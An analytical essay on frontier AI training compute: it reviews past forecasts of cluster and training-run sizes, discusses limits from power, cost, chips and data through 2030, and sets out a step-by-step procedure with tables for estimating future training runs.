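Serving users takes a large share of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute for inference. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP training run would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible".

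Experiments use much of the remaining compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI uses about $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining, but also expects that the model cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. The final run therefore accounted for perhaps 4% to 10% of a year's spending on research computing. OpenAI's spending was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5, although its final run took less.

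Reinforcement learning changed which runs were worth doing. Until 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for training reasoning models made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that they allowed a developer to get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute:

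| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older approach | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With the new methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

This is a rough illustration, and the saving depends on the task, but it explains why a company with more chips than ever might train a smaller model. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI could not have scaled up the new methods to GPT-4.5's size in time. Larger models make experiments slower and more expensive, OpenAI lacked suitable training tasks, and competitors were pressing it to release a model.

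The saving happens only once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and any further growth would need a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next main model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

Deadlines also limit the length of a run. A developer that trains for 50 days instead of 100 uses half as much compute on the same cluster, but can release the model sooner and start the next one with better methods.

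These reasons are enough to explain the gap. Suppose a developer has a site with a million H100-equivalents. It uses 44% for inference, divides the rest equally between experiments and the main run, and trains for 60 days. The run then takes

6.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> × 0.28 × 0.6 ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP,

a sixth of what the whole site could do in 100 days.

Part of the gap also comes from comparing one company's training run with another company's site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. SpaceXAI owns the largest site but shares it with Anthropic and Cursor.

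It is also not entirely clear what counts as training compute. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller one's total. Two forecasters who agree on all the facts could therefore give totals for the same model that differ by a large factor.

### How well did earlier forecasts do?

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the largest training cluster would have about one million H100-equivalents in 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, Colossus 2 passed that level in June. In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the site at 1.5 million. Even if that estimate is 30% too high, the forecast was right about the size of the largest site.

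It is less clear whether anyone has a training cluster of this size. Three users share Colossus 2, and there is no public evidence that a single training run has used a million H100-equivalents.

SemiAnalysis expected clusters of 300,000 GPUs in 2025. The largest number of NVIDIA GPUs on one site that year was 230,000, at Colossus 1. Colossus 2 passed 300,000 in June 2026, so the forecast was about six months early for a single site. The two Memphis sites together had 340,000 GPUs by the end of 2025, so the forecast would have been right if it had counted all of one company's GPUs in one city.

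Pilz and colleagues extrapolated from Colossus 1 in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips. Their growth rate of 1.6 a year implies

200,000 × 1.6<sup>1.83</sup> ≈ 470,000 chips

at the end of 2026. Their published path has rounded values of 300,000 chips for June 2026 and 500,000 for June 2027, which would put the end of 2026 at only about 390,000. Colossus 2 had an estimated 583,000 GPUs in December, and New Carlisle had about 1.15 million of Amazon's slower chips.

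| Forecast | Predicted | Latest estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, for 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 million in June, 1.475 million in December | Right for a site; unproven for a single run |
| SemiAnalysis, for 2025 | 300,000 GPUs | 230,000; over 300,000 in June 2026 | About six months early |
| Pilz and colleagues, chips at the end of 2026 | 470,000 | 583,000 GPUs, or 1.15 million of any make | Too low by a factor of 1.2 or 2.4 |
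| Pilz and colleagues, computing power | 1.07 million H100-equivalents | 1.475 million | Too low by a factor of 1.4 |
| Pilz and colleagues, facility power | 1.1 GW | About 1.6 GW | Too low by a factor of 1.5 |

The facility power in the last row is Epoch AI's 1,246 MW of IT power multiplied by 1.3 for cooling and other overheads.

Pilz and colleagues warned that growth rates for company-owned systems alone would give higher values. Government machines had lowered the average rates, and companies were always going to build the largest site. The company-only rates, 1.8x a year for chips and 2.7x a year for performance, give about 590,000 chips and 1.23 million H100-equivalents. The chip count almost exactly matches Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, and the performance figure is within the estimate's margin of error.

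Forecasts of training runs were less accurate. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have taken 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if OpenAI had continued its pattern of 100-fold increases, but it took less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, a run of 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP should have followed Grok 4 by July 2026. Grok 4 was still the largest known run then, and even the outside guess for Mythos is less than half the projected size.

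Announced training runs are weaker evidence than the site estimates because an unannounced run could be much larger, and companies can hide the size of a run more easily than they can hide a gigawatt campus.

Epoch AI also projected that developers would release about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027. Anthropic's statement makes that projection look too high, because outsiders had assumed that several of Anthropic's models were above that threshold. A fair count would need similar statements from the other companies.

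### Limits between now and 2030

The next limit is the building schedule. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 itself has since grown by a third beyond the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expected then. The next larger sites in the June projections are:

| Site | Projected date | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 in December 2026 |
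|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (Google) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | × 1.4 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million | × 2.4 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million | × 2.5 |

Growth from October 2026 to January 2028 would then be about 2.1 times a year, well below the recent trend of 3.3. Epoch AI describes the sites as a return to the trend, but Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents would be near the bottom of the 90% prediction interval for January 2028, below the fitted value of a little over 5 million.

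Aschenbrenner's table continues with 10 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Reaching that would require a site with almost three times Hyperion's projected capacity by the end of 2028. Epoch AI finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years, so construction would probably have to be under way already or start very soon.

Training runs could keep growing even if sites stopped growing for a while. A developer that uses a tenth of its capacity for its largest run could train a model several times larger without new chips by diverting capacity from users and experiments.

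Pilz and colleagues projected that a leading site in 2030 would have 2 million chips, 20 million H100-equivalents and 9 GW of power. Colossus 2 is ahead of their projected path, so leading sites could grow more slowly than they assumed and still reach those values by June 2030.

| | Colossus 2, December 2026 | Projection for June 2030 | Growth per year still needed | Rate in the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
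| Chips | 583,000 | 2 million | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.475 million | 20 million | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Facility power | 1.6 GW | 9 GW | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Power is probably the hardest of these. Pilz and colleagues compare 9 GW to the output of nine nuclear reactors and know of no industrial facility that uses several gigawatts. They thought a 2 GW system was likely feasible in 2028, but expected a 9 GW one to face problems with permits, equipment and local opposition. Spreading a training run over several sites is the main way around this limit, so the largest run could keep growing after the largest site stops growing.

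Cost is the next constraint. The hardware for the projected site would cost about $200 billion in 2025 dollars, and the buildings another $90 billion at $10 billion per gigawatt. In 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide, and AWS more than $100 billion. The total of about $290 billion would be more than half of the $500 billion that OpenAI announced for all of Stargate over four years. A site of this size is possible only if investors expect AI revenue to keep growing very quickly.

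The cost of individual runs supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If Grok 4 cost $500 million in mid-2025, a run on that trend would cost $21 billion in mid-2028 and about $260 billion in mid-2030. Better chips help, but their performance per dollar improves by only 49% a year.

Chip supply looks less restrictive. Pilz and colleagues start from annual production of 2 million to 4.5 million AI chips and assume that it grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year. After five years, production would be between

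2 million × 1.3<sup>5</sup> ≈ 7.4 million and 4.5 million × 2<sup>5</sup> = 144 million chips.

The 2 million chips for one site would be 27% of a year's production in the first case and 1% in the second. Even 27% is possible, though it would leave fewer chips for other buyers.

Training runs cannot get much longer either. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Pilz and colleagues calculate that runs would last 16 months in 2030 if their length kept growing by 1.4 times a year. A run that long would probably be a mistake, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods and still finish with a better model.

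If training runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold, using the rate of growth in run length from Pilz and colleagues. It falls to 2.9-fold if longer runs account for a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Developers could make up the difference only by building larger clusters, using more sites or using a larger share of each site.

There may also be too little text to train on. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* forecasts that a leading model in 2031 will use only 11 times as much pretraining compute as one in 2028, which is growth of about 2.2 times a year. It also forecasts that the shortage of training data will grow from 4-fold to 15-fold over the same period.

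### Progress has sped up faster than compute

Larger training runs are only one source of better models. The clearest recent evidence comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports this loss as log-perplexity, giving about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major mathematical results in 2026. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and the later model 47%.

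OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The largest clusters grew roughly threefold a year both before and after February 2026, so their growth did not become seven times as fast that year. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so if compute grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly.

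OpenAI could still have had compute in reserve. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with Spud in about March 2026 and could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused capacity at once. If OpenAI's largest cluster had grown at the same rate as the overall record, 3.3 times a year, then after two years it would have had about 11 times the computing power used for the company's last successful large run.

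OpenAI's pretraining losses are consistent with this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's clusters grew enormously in that time. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without separating the two, and a smaller part to AI automating the research.

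The measurements may not account for OpenAI's change of tokenizer after GPT-4, a concern thezvi mentions. The test set is also small, and loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which drove most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025. These problems could change the ratio of seven but are unlikely to explain the whole acceleration.

Anthropic provides stronger evidence that AI progress can outpace growth in compute. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and found that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out increased computing power as the cause, although Anthropic was using more of it. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of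 the reasoning behind that estimate.

Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Together with the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP limit on most of its models, this means the company made some of the best models of 2026 with about five times GPT-4's compute. Its training runs were much smaller than a forecast based on the largest cluster would have predicted, and they produced much stronger models than their size would suggest.

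### A forecasting procedure

A useful forecast starts with the sites and works towards the run:

1. Choose the date when training starts, which is usually at least several months before the model's release.
2. Estimate the capacity of the largest site available to each developer at that date. For the next two years, projects under construction are a better guide than a growth rate.
3. Estimate the share of that capacity that the main run will use. The long-term average of about 10% is a reasonable low value and Grok 4's share of Colossus 1, roughly 60%, a high one.
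4. Choose a utilisation. Meta's 16-bit rate on H100s corresponds to 20% of the 8-bit peak, and a very good 8-bit run might reach 40%.
5. Choose a length, normally 60 to 120 days.
6. Multiply the middle values, then combine the uncertainties.

For a run on the largest site in December 2026, the middle values are 1.475 million H100-equivalents, a share of 25%, a utilisation of 28% and 85 days:

1.475 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.25 × 0.28 × 7.3 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

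The capacity could be wrong by a factor of 1.3, the share by 2.5, and the utilisation and length by 1.4 each. Multiplying all four would give a factor of 6.4, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.26² + 0.92² + 0.34² + 0.34²) ≈ 1.07,

which corresponds to a factor of 2.9. The result is a range of about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The share causes most of the uncertainty, so one disclosure about how a developer divides its chips would improve the forecast more than a perfect count of the chips.

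The next table applies the same method to later dates. It allows capacity to be off by a factor of 1.5 for 2028 and 2.5 for 2030. The ranges are meant to contain the true value about 80% of the time, but they rely on judgement and on few known runs. The last column starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and assumes growth of five times a year.

| Start of training | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Likely range (FLOP) | Whole site, 100 days at 35% (FLOP) | Fivefold growth from Grok 4 (FLOP) |
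|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1.475 million | 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| January 2028 | 3.7 million | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

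The same method gives 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for a run on Colossus 1 in early 2025, with a range of 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Grok 4 falls near the top, partly because its share set the upper limit. The record run should usually be in the upper half of the range, since several developers compete to set the record and the one that commits the largest share of its chips is likely to do so.

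The fivefold trend is above the likely range at all three dates. By January 2028, it exceeds what the largest expected site could do in 100 days if it did nothing else, and by mid-2030 it is about 12 times what the largest site could do in that time. Fourfold growth, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, would still require almost four times the capacity of the 2030 site. Runs of 200 days, training across several sites and 4-bit numbers could close part of the gap. Without them, training compute will have to grow more slowly than it has since 2020, even if the sites grow as Pilz and colleagues projected.
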